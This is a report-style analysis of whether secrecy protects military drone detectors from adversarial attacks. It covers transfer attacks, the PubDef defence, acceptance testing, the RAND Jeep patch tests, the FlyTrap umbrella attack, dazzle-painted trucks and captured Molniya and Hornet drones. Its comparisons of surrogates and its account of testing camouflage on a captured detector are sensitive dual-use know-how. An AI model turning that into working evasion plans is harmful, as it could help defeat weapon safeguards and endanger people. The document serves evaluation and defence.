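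On KITTI, a collection of street scenes for self-driving cars, the attack's transfer to Faster R-CNN looks much stronger, at 78% to 86%, partly because Faster R-CNN had more precision to lose. It scored 0.55 without an attack, against 0.38 for the smallest DETR. Relative to those scores, an attack designed on that DETR cut the DETR's precision by 88% and Faster R-CNN's by about 47%. Hiding the type of detector would therefore roughly halve the damage in both collections. All the detectors in each comparison were trained on the same pictures, so an attacker without those pictures might do worse. Nazeri and colleagues leave YOLO, the family most relevant to small drones, to future work.

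### Hardened models

The evidence that secrecy helps is strongest for models that already resist attack. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, argue that researchers had mostly tested black-box attacks on weak targets and with large changes to the picture. They set a limit of 4/255 and ran 13 well-known black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the three most recent attacks succeeded between 81% and 90% of the time. That leaves 10 points at most for secrecy to protect. After adversarial training the picture changed completely:

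| What the attacker uses | Hardened ResNet-50 | Swin-L, a much larger hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Many queries, no surrogate | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| The best pure transfer attack, ordinary surrogate | 2.9% | 1.1% |

On this evidence, a buyer who keeps Swin-L's weights secret reduces the attacker's success rate from about one in four to one in ninety. But those attacks used ordinary models as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues used hardened ones, the success rate of one transfer attack on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The rate for another method, which also uses feedback from the target to decide how much to rely on each surrogate, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. An attacker with the weights still succeeded roughly twice as often as that, but most of the apparent protection had come from the use of ordinary surrogates.

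Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same problem in a larger set of tests, with nine attacks and 181 models. They calculate that evaluations using only ordinary surrogates can understate the damage to hardened models by a factor of up to 3.73. They also asked how much it helps to conceal whether a model is hardened at all. For their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, the target's error rates were:

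| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an ordinary surrogate | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Attacker uses a hardened surrogate | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Across nine attacks and two image datasets, Fenaux and colleagues never found that secrecy gave a benefit much above one point. In one case, an attacker who guesses wrongly about a hardened target does only about half as much damage as one who guesses correctly. But the owner does better with a hardened model whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the attacker can infer that the target is hardened and use a hardened surrogate. Secrecy then gives no protection. On ImageNet, the owner does slightly better by sometimes using an ordinary model so that the attacker can't predict the choice, and keeping that choice secret gives a benefit of 0.34 points.

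Some defences add a purifier, a filter that cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that attacks designed on one public purifier and used against others succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The attackers had the target's classifier and lacked only its purifier. This suggests that keeping the purifier secret adds very little protection once an enemy has the rest of the system, but the figure does not measure the protection gained by keeping the classifier's weights secret.

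The same paper warns that many experiments exaggerate transfer by allowing changes of up to 16/255. Changes that large can damage a picture enough to confuse almost any model, even models that share no particular weakness. This may explain part of the high success rates that Liu and colleagues obtained in 2016 with even larger changes. These results are hard to compare with those for a printed sheet, which can completely change the part of the picture it covers but none of the rest.

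### Training against public surrogates

The best technical case for a black-box standard comes from PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' defense against attacks from public models. They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses a public model and a method of attack, and the defender chooses which model to deploy. In a small version of the game, they trained four models, each to resist attacks from a different public surrogate. If both sides choose as well as they can, the deployed model classifies 73% of the attacked pictures correctly. But a single model trained against all four surrogates at once classified 90% to 96% correctly, depending on the surrogate.

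PubDef builds on this result. The developer sorts public models into four groups by how their makers trained them:

- ordinary training
- hardening against small changes to every pixel
- hardening against changes of limited total size
- training to cope with blur, noise and similar corruption

The developer then picks one model from each group, generates adversarial examples on it, and mixes these into the training pictures. (For ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues used three groups because public models hardened against changes of limited total size were hard to find.) Ordinary adversarial training generates new examples against the model being trained throughout training, but PubDef's examples don't depend on that model, so the developer can prepare them in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this cuts training time roughly in half.

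On ImageNet, the strongest of the 264 transfer attacks reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 80% to 0%. The best comparable model hardened against white-box attacks fell from 63% to 36%. PubDef fell from 79% to 63%, which matches the hardened model's accuracy without an attack. PubDef was trained against only three of the 264 attacks and scored 70.6% against those three, so most of its resistance carried over to surrogates and methods not used in its training. Attacks designed on several public models at once did no better than attacks designed on the best single model.

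PubDef alone gives little protection against an attacker who can send queries. Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to each input, which makes the model's answers less informative to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy after 1,000 queries from 9% to 80% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 96% to 89%. With the same noise, a model hardened against white-box attacks scored 79% after the queries and 85% on clean pictures, so most of PubDef's advantage over it disappeared.

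PubDef would be the right choice for a buyer who knew that the enemy had only public surrogate models. But it would fail a white-box acceptance test, because it has no resistance to an attacker who has the weights. This is the strongest objection to requiring white-box robustness everywhere.

PubDef is designed for attackers who cannot train or fine-tune a network, perhaps for lack of pictures, expertise or money. But Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-financed attacker could probably train a private surrogate and might get past the defence. Most states could afford to do this, and Jalwana and colleagues trained suitable surrogates with a web crawler and some manual sorting.

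PubDef's own tests also suggest that the defence might be much weaker against a private surrogate trained in a way not covered by its four groups of public models, although no result above tests that directly. When Sitawarin and colleagues left one group out of the defence's training, accuracy under the strongest attack fell by 28.5% for the group hardened against changes of limited total size and by 31.7% for the group trained on corrupted data. The defence works well against unfamiliar models from the groups it was trained on.

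Attack methods also improve after a defence is finished. Like PubDef, the older defence *ensemble adversarial training* trains a model on attacks from other networks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that a newer transfer attack succeeded 96%, 93% and 90% of the time against three models with the older defence. PubDef uses a more varied set of surrogates and may hold up better, but a drone's acceptance score against this year's transfer attacks may not stay accurate for its whole service life.

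*Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different defence against transfer. The model guesses at random on ordinary pictures and works properly only when the software adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to every input. This is meant to give the model different weaknesses from those an attacker will find on a surrogate. It also avoids the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which they report lowers a standard ResNet-50 from 76% to 64% on clean ImageNet pictures. But a drone has to carry the trigger along with the weights, so an enemy who can read the weights can probably read the trigger too.

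### What a black-box test measures

All these results depend on the surrogates as much as on the target. The tester in a black-box test does not measure how well the drone's model resists attack in general, only how well it resists patterns from the surrogates on the tester's computer. How the tester combines the results matters too. Suppose a contract allows attacks to succeed with at most 25% of pictures, and the tester tries five surrogates. The numbers here are invented:

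| Tester's surrogate | Attack success against the drone's model |
|---|---|
| An older public detector of a different design | 4% |
| A public detector with different pretraining | 6% |
| A detector trained from scratch on web pictures | 9% |
| A hardened public detector | 14% |
| A detector fine-tuned from the drone's own public base | 67% |
| **Average of the five** | **20%: pass** |
| **Worst of the five** | **67%: fail** |

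The enemy will attack with the best surrogate available, so the worst result is a more sensible basis for a decision than the average. It is also harder to manipulate. If the vendor persuades the tester to add five more weak surrogates at 5% each, the average falls to 12.5%, but the worst result stays at 67%.

The worst result still depends on which models are on the list. If the list omits the fine-tuned detector, the average drops to about 8% and the worst result to 14%, so the drone passes on both measures. A tester who doesn't know which public base the vendor used could easily leave that detector out, but an enemy might identify the base from the vendor's software licences.

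A white-box test avoids this dependence. An attacker with the weights can also run every transfer attack on an offline copy and keep whichever works, so a model that truly resists all white-box attacks within some limit also resists all transfer attacks within that limit. Resisting transfer attacks does not guarantee resistance to white-box attacks, as PubDef shows. Djilani and colleagues found that models with better white-box scores generally did better against black-box attacks too, but the two kinds of test can still rank models differently. The model ranked second in their white-box test combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled hardened models ranked far lower, probably because the ordinary surrogates resembled its ordinary half.

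Cox and Bunzel propose a way to choose surrogates for testers who must work with them. They argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate and attack, so the tester should pick a small set that covers different kinds of weakness. They measure the similarity between networks with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The tester shows the same pictures to two networks and records, for each network, which pictures produce similar internal activity. CKA compares the two records and gives a score from 0 to 1.

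The tester would use at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should be similar to the target, with a CKA of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one should be dissimilar, with a CKA of about 0.35 or lower. A regression would then estimate the overall risk from the results. The suggested thresholds are based on the scores of convolutional networks, the traditional kind for images, most pairs of which score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel say testers should adjust the thresholds by experiment for each application.

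In the invented example, this rule would probably have led the tester to look for something like the fine-tuned detector, which is clearly better than using whatever models are convenient. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments of their own, so it is unclear how close the estimate would come to the damage a capable enemy could do. Two surrogates with the same CKA score can also differ in pretraining or hardening, both of which had large effects in the studies above.

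Testing with CKA can also miss a dangerous surrogate. Rotating a network's internal numbers doesn't change the score, but stretching some of them more than others can. The example from Gupta and colleagues showed that two networks can differ in this way and still give the same answer to every picture. A tester might therefore classify a surrogate as dissimilar even though every attack designed on it would work on the target.

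Finally, the tester cannot calculate CKA from the drone's outputs alone, because it requires the target model's internal activations. The vendor has to give the tester access to the model's internals or do the calculation itself, in which case the tester has to trust the result. A vendor willing to give that access could also let the tester run the white-box attack.

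## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most transfer experiments alter the pixels of an image file. An army has to put its pattern on a real vehicle, where it must work in dust, in changing light and from whatever angle the drone approaches. The December 2022 RAND report by Zhang and colleagues, the most detailed sceptical study of that problem in a military setting, concludes that attacks meant to hide objects are possible in theory but infeasible in most cases.

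### Hiding a Jeep

In their report, Zhang and colleagues imagined a near-future conflict in which the US side, Blue, searches for a valuable piece of equipment belonging to its enemy, Red. Blue has camera images, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes as the sensor moves. AI models search all three, software combines their detections, and human analysts check whatever the software reports. Red could hide the equipment or flood Blue with decoys, but Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding. They also assumed that Red cannot break into Blue's computers, so Red has to alter the equipment or the signals it gives off.

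Zhang and colleagues tested how an attacker's knowledge affects an attack on a classifier that was 73% accurate. The attack cut accuracy to 8% with the weights, 10% with the architecture and training data, 15% with only the architecture, 16% with only the data, and 18% with none of these. Blurring the least informed attacker's training pictures, to imitate a different camera, weakened the attack by just two percentage points. These small differences fit poorly with the report's emphasis on "high knowledge requirements". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so uniform that anyone can train a good surrogate. They also used a single-step attack, and one with many steps might have gained more from the weights.

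To test whether the attack could be delivered physically, the researchers put printed patches on a Jeep, drove it through woodland and high desert, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three detectors. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. Outdoors, the patches could still confuse the detectors at 100 feet, where two of the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The detectors also weren't ideal for the test, since none had a "Jeep" category and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

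The effect of distance follows from basic optics. An object of width s at distance d takes up

p = f · s / d

pixels in the picture, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If a patch one metre wide works at up to 30 metres, the same camera would require a patch four metres wide at 120 metres. Zhang and colleagues compare their test with a plausible mission in which an aircraft at 25,000 feet looks at a target 250 kilometres away. They expect Red to need patches at least as big as football fields, which no vehicle can carry.

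But that estimate depends on the lens. If a camera zooms in until the Jeep fills as many pixels as before, the patch's details become visible again too. The patches failed because the detectors needed fewer pixels to find the Jeep than the patches needed to work. A pattern with coarse features that covers the whole vehicle might work with fewer pixels.

Hiding from video is also harder than hiding in a single image. At 30 frames a second, a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames would still let the detector find it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough for good software to track it. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes frames are independent. Successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the true chance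 could be anywhere from 5% to nearly 99%.

### Which objections survive a capture

Zhang and colleagues give three main reasons for their conclusion: attackers need too much knowledge, they lack a practical way to deliver the pattern, and simpler tricks often take fewer resources and work better. Their audio tests support the last point. Reducing the sampling rate of a voice recording cut a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 32%, while an adversarial attack cut it only to 70%. The comparison is a little unfair, since that attack's designers built it to fool transcription software.

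Capturing a model gives the attacker the missing knowledge but does not answer the other two objections. The Jeep test already assumed that Red had the model, so its result would be the same after a capture. A buyer who cites the RAND report as a reason to skip white-box testing is therefore relying mainly on the delivery problem rather than on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Department of Defense to protect its weights and training data and, in their summary, recommend assessing how leaked knowledge of a model would affect attacks.

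The delivery problem may also be easier for attackers today than the report suggests. Its scenario involves distant surveillance, but a drone that rams its target has to come close. The patch method dates from 2019, and the tests covered one vehicle. A pattern that the drone can make out only in the last 30 metres may come too late to stop it from choosing the truck, but could still disturb the software that keeps the drone pointed at the truck.

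Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to civilian research in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that papers on attacks tend to start from privileged access to the model and skip the work of obtaining it. In one of their examples, a nurse or doctor hides improper access to patient records from a hospital's monitoring software. The attack assumes that this person has the software's weights. Getting them would probably require help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the software altogether.

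Eykholt and colleagues also point out that attackers who probe a model with queries behave very differently from ordinary users, so the owner can often spot them early. Both arguments are strong for a model on a hospital's server, but much weaker for one on a drone that an enemy can capture and study offline.

### Physical tests since 2022

Several newer studies report better physical results than RAND's, though mostly on toy vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns designed using one detector, YOLOv3, without access to the others they were tested on. Its real-world tests used 1:24 scale cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of models, using a 1:18 scale car photographed at various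 angles and distances. The rates were higher in simulation, and the paper attributes most of the drop to differences between simulated and real scenes. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), every attack on printed vehicles 180 millimetres long succeeded, but there were few test pictures.

A scale model reproduces the geometry quite well. A 1:18 car photographed from 5 metres fills as much of the picture as a real car at 90 metres. But the model doesn't reproduce haze, mud, a vibrating camera or 90 metres of air, and the printer has to cover only a few hundred square centimetres accurately. These results show that patterns can survive printing and changes of viewpoint, but they leave open whether a crew could paint one on a truck.

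Finished products can also behave differently from the research models inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems that read road signs. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they detect. To hide a sign, an attacker then has to fool the detector throughout the approach, because one correct reading may be enough. A drone with similar memory would be harder to hide from, since occasional correct frames like those in RAND's work may be enough for it too.

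### Pulling a drone closer

The best public evidence from flying drones is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Irvine that appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The researchers attacked drones that automatically follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the software draw a smaller box inside the umbrella. The software treats the shrinking box as a sign that the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer.

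The formula for p shows how far it will come. If the drone starts at distance d₀, it stops at

d = λ · r · d₀

where λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's, and r is the size of the false box divided by the umbrella's. If the umbrella is as large as the person (λ = 1) and the box covers half its width (r = 0.5), a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 6. To bring it closer still, the box has to keep shrinking during the approach. Xie and colleagues therefore simulate the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and optimise one pattern for all of them. The result looks like a cascade of nested shapes.

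The first tests used patterns made with full knowledge of the tracking model. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the box returned to its original size. Patterns made with the progressive method brought the drone to within half a metre every time, for both models tested with that method. Patterns made without it never brought the drone that close, although nearly all brought it to within 6 metres. The often-quoted 100% success rate at 9 metres is less informative because some trials started closer than that.

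They then flew three commercial drones without access to any of their models, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed or came within reach (0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

This was a pure transfer attack, and it worked on products whose makers had not published the weights or architecture. In one demonstration, the umbrella drew in the Mini 4 Pro, and Xie and colleagues caught it with a net gun. They note that someone who captures a drone this way can reverse-engineer it, so an attacker who starts without the weights could use the attack to get them.

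The sample is small, and six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The distances are also short. In separate tests with recorded video, the patterns worked well up to 20 metres and sometimes at 30 or 40. The person has to notice the drone and point the umbrella to within about ten degrees of it.

Only one umbrella design fooled the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues had made it without the progressive method, using a public tracker called MixFormer as the surrogate, and its pattern happened to resemble a standing person. In digital tests on other research trackers, patterns of this simpler kind scored 13.1% on average, compared with 4.0% for the progressive ones. Against the models they were designed on, the progressive patterns did better, scoring 53.6% compared with 33.9%. These scores average success over many thresholds, so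 they are much lower than the success rate in flight. Keeping the drones' models secret therefore stopped the more powerful attack but not the simpler one. Someone who extracted the weights from a DJI drone could probably build the more powerful version for it.

Because of the human shape, it is also unclear how much the optimisation contributed. For comparison, Xie and colleagues pasted a photograph of the tracked person onto the umbrella in their test videos, which requires no machine learning. When the photograph matched the person and place in the video, it scored 36.0%, slightly more than the simpler optimised patterns. With an unfamiliar person and place, it scored only 12.6%, while the progressive patterns still scored 34.0%. The commercial drones were tested only with optimised umbrellas, so a drawing of a person might have worked on them too.

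### How conspicuous the attacks are

An attack also has to escape notice if a human or a filter examines the pictures. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks that use a model's confidence scores but not its weights. One was the researchers' own method, ECLIPSE, which estimates the gradient from the model's answers and blurs the estimate to reduce the number of queries needed. Each attack altered photographs of cats until a classifier labelled them as dogs. The researchers then compressed the pictures as JPEG files, trained a second program to spot the altered ones, and asked 127 people how altered each picture looked.

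| Attack | Lost almost no effect after compression | Automatic detection score | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |

The detection score is the chance that the program ranks an altered picture as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. No attack did best on all three tests. Compression did the most damage to the attack that people found hardest to notice. ECLIPSE offered the best balance, but it typically needed about 8,000 queries for each picture. An attacker could not send that many to a drone in flight, but could easily send them to a captured one on a bench.

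Panebianco and colleagues worked only with digital files and left printed attacks to future work. The compression result matters most where the detector runs on video that a drone has compressed and transmitted. A detector on board the drone may process the camera's images before they are compressed.

A printed pattern that people notice can still work in some places but will fail in others. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9% found the umbrella pattern suspicious, but they were members of the public judging umbrellas. A soldier watching for trucks will quickly notice one in strange colours. *VFACamou* (2026) criticises existing adversarial camouflage for being conspicuous, and proposes clothing patterns that blend into the surroundings while reducing detection. Its tests on eight detectors suggest that the two aims can be combined, at least for clothing.

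### Tyres and painted trucks

Armies have been trying to confuse machine vision in the field for several years, apparently without any of this mathematics. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Russia began covering parked bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres around August 2023. The tyres were probably meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored pictures. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings.

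Moore's remark supports the idea that tyres can work, but Moore gave no numbers to show how often they do. It also doesn't show that tyres saved an aircraft. Moore was more interested in speed and, DefenseScoop reported, contrasted the time it takes to throw tyres onto a wing with the time it takes to train a model.

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks in high-contrast paint. Newdick describes at least two designs, one with zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes, covering most of the vehicle, including the wheels. RFE/RL reported in June that Ukraine was then using drones such as the US-made Hornet to hit trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. A Hornet reportedly costs $6,000 and can fly itself into a target its operator has selected.

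No public evidence shows that Russia computed either pattern from a model, whether captured or surrogate. Nobody has published a measurement of how well the paint works. That would require comparing how often drones find painted and unpainted trucks under similar conditions, and Ukraine has good reason to keep such figures secret. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting.

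The experts RFE/RL interviewed expect some effect. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that patterns missing from the training pictures would certainly affect a detector's performance. He also said developers can't simply make a military detector more tolerant of strange appearances, because a model that has learned to find military buses should not count school buses as military. The narrow definition protects civilians, but it probably also makes a repainted military vehicle easier to miss.

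Any one design is unlikely to work for long. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects developers to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which the painters can change the design and start again. Newdick adds that the paint could make vehicles easier to find, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and developers could train drones to look for the pattern itself.

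### Unfamiliar appearance and optimised attack

The tyres and the paint make an object look unlike the training pictures. An optimised attack, by contrast, uses a model to find the change that does the most damage. Both can lower a detector's confidence, but they demand very different things of the attacker:

| | Unfamiliar appearance | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | That the enemy uses machine vision, and roughly what it looks for | A suitable surrogate, or the weights |
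| Skills and equipment | Paint, tyres, people to apply them | Machine learning expertise, computing power, accurate printing or painting |
| Feedback | Which vehicles survive | Scores from the surrogate or a captured copy |
| What capture adds | A way to compare designs before painting | Exact gradients as well |

The linear model from the worked example shows what the attacker gains from optimisation. An attacker who knew its weights, (3, 2, −2, 1), could lower the score by 8e. Someone who shifts each of the four inputs by e in a random direction has 16 possible patterns, of which seven lower the score, seven raise it and two leave it unchanged. The typical change is about 4.2e, up or down. A real detector's confidence probably falls more often than it rises when a truck looks strange, since the detector was trained on ordinary trucks. But someone who paints a truck without knowing the model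 can still choose a design that has no effect or makes the truck easier to detect.

Larger changes to the image make up for some of this poor aim. The digital attacks changed each pixel by a few steps out of 255, while white paint on dark green can change it by well over a hundred. The stripes are also about as coarse as the truck's own features, so an image detailed enough to identify the truck will usually show them too. They therefore avoid much of the scale problem that made the patches on RAND's Jeep ineffective.

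A captured detector would help a military camouflage its vehicles even if nobody on its side could compute a gradient. They could photograph a truck painted in twenty designs, run the photos through the detector, and paint the fleet in the design that scored lowest.

The distinction also matters for acceptance tests. A tester who tries only small printed patches, with or without access to the weights, may miss the detector's weakness to zebra stripes, so the set of allowed changes, Δ, has to include repainting the whole vehicle. The tester should also try random designs with the same contrast and coverage as the optimised ones. If the random designs do nearly as well, the detector's main problem is unfamiliar vehicles, and more varied training pictures may be a better remedy than adversarial training.

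### Other sensors and human confirmation

Paint mainly affects cameras that work in visible light. Newdick writes that the patterns may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. A thermal camera records heat, so a warm engine should look much the same under white stripes as under plain green. A pattern optimised for a colour camera would probably also have little effect on a thermal detector, unless the attacker could control the vehicle's temperature.

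Radar requires another method. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal corner reflectors one foot wide, which show up as bright spots on radar images. Placing them on vehicles reduced a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining restored it to 56%. Reflectors placed at random had no effect. Bright spots also attract attention, so the reflectors might reveal the vehicle Red wanted to hide.

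A drone with several kinds of sensor is therefore harder to fool, if its software combines their readings sensibly. Zhang and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote among sensors, and cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. The software also discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time it changed its classification, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Extra sensors also add weight and cost, so a manufacturer of cheap attack drones may leave them out.

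Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that a human always authorises Ukrainian drone strikes. Human confirmation is a good defence against faked targets. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on concrete at its bases, and a person who looks closely may see that they are paint even if the software doesn't. Human confirmation protects less well against hiding. In RAND's scenario, the analysts check only what the software has reported, so they never see a vehicle that it missed. Newdick suspects that the truck paint is meant for the search phase, before an operator has a target to consider.

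An operator watching the live video can spot a zebra-striped truck that the software has missed. But the Hornet's design could let one person supervise several drones at once. As operators supervise more drones, they can watch less of the video from each one and depend more on the detector to direct their attention.

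## How likely is capture, and how soon does a countermeasure follow?

Several of the attacks described so far are easier for an army that has a working copy of its enemy's detector. An attack drone normally destroys its computer when it explodes, so to get a copy the army needs a drone whose warhead failed, or one that a jammer or a net brought down in one piece. Both sides in Ukraine recovered weapons with onboard AI in 2026, but they have published very uneven accounts of what they found inside.

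### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane and flies 50 to 60 kilometres. *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026 Russia tested a version in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia that picks its own target. This version carries a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same small computer as the truck-hunting drone in the first section. It has no antenna, so Ukrainian jammers have no control signal to block. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun deploying the drones in large numbers and that drone detectors, which listen for radio signals, would no longer protect people (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped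 drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

Three days later about six of them flew at the city together without transmitting. Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, for the *New York Times*. Operators had sent one drone towards a petrol station and left the software to choose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

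Some of the test drones hit the ground without exploding and stayed intact. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. The officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted. Investigators could therefore view the terrain images the drone used to navigate and work out from its code which types of object it had been trained to attack. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that Ukraine had previously established mostly that Russian weapons contained the hardware, not what it did.

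Apart from Nvidia's confirmation, nearly all of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from intact test drones also lacked encryption, whereas Kramer describes only the module from the attack. It is therefore unclear how many unencrypted computers Ukraine has, but even one would be enough if they all carry the same model.

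None of these reports states that anyone copied the weights or used them to design an attack. The weights were almost certainly on board, since a drone with no radio link has to carry its own network, and people who could read the list of targets could plausibly have copied the weights file too. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov also told Radio NV that the drones usually use YOLOv5. YOLOv5 is a public design, so anyone with the weights file could probably load it with free software and start computing gradients.

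If Ukraine had found an attack, it would have good reason not to announce it. Beskrestnov said in July that the military would look for countermeasures quietly, so the lack of a public announcement is only weak evidence that no attack exists.

The list of targets is useful to defenders even without the weights. If they learn that drones are targeting a city's propane tanks, they can move the tanks, put sheds over them or station gunners beside them. The terrain images could also help them guess the approach routes. None of these measures requires computing a gradient, and a drone could resist every adversarial pattern and still be vulnerable to them.

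Ukraine obtained a computer it could read less than four months after the first test flights. The flights began in May, a photographer took a picture of an investigator with a recovered Molniya on 24 July, and the *New York Times* published the findings on 24 August.

### The Hornet

The Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against trucks, looks like the case most favourable to secrecy. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured one and taken it apart. According to the article, which draws on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, they got the hardware but not the proprietary software that makes the drone work.

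The evidence that the Russian laboratory failed to read the software is very thin. The article names no engineer who examined the computer, doesn't describe the computer's condition, and doesn't explain how anyone outside the laboratory could know about the failure. It also doesn't make clear which software it means. The drone may have erased or encrypted its storage. Or the missing software may be the source code and development tools, which a manufacturer wouldn't put on the drone anyway. In that case Russia could have had the weights from the start, because the Hornet can steer itself into a target and must carry whatever it needs to do so.

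Russian statements since then suggest the opposite, with equally little proof. In July, Life.ru's *В американских дронах Hornet нашли смартфонные чипы* (2026) reported that the Hornet's computer uses a chip found in most modern smartphones. In October, Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, described how the drone works (Lenta.ru, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, 2026). By his account, the drone has data on its starting point, its direction and how far it must fly. It reaches a road, turns along it, switches on its recognition system and searches for the types of object in its database. The description is fairly detailed, but an engineer could have worked out much of it by watching where Hornets fly and what they hit.

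On 6 December Kuzyakin went much further and told the news agency TASS that engineers had broken into the computer itself. According to Миронов's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026), they connected it to a flight simulator and had it fly missions, find targets and attack them until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin called this a "cybernetic sleep" and said the engineers also gained access to protocols and data libraries. According to Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026), the engineers were as interested in the developers' mistakes as in their achievements.

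If this is true, the engineers can at least query the model, even if the weights remain locked, and can test paint schemes on virtual trucks. It is not known whether the "data libraries" include the weights.

Kuzyakin designs competing drones and has an obvious interest in boasting, and the reports include no files or test results. Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) reports a prediction by Yuri Knutov, a military commentator, that the hack would let Russia copy American technology, but his prediction assumes the hack is real. The capture of the airframe is the best supported part of the story. On the software, a buyer has only contradictory statements from the two sides, both unsupported.

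### Other losses

For most other captured weapons, the public knows only that someone has the wreckage:

| Weapon | Who recovered it | What is public about its software |
|---|---|---|
| HX-2, a German attack drone that Ukraine uses | Russia, by February 2026 | Nothing |
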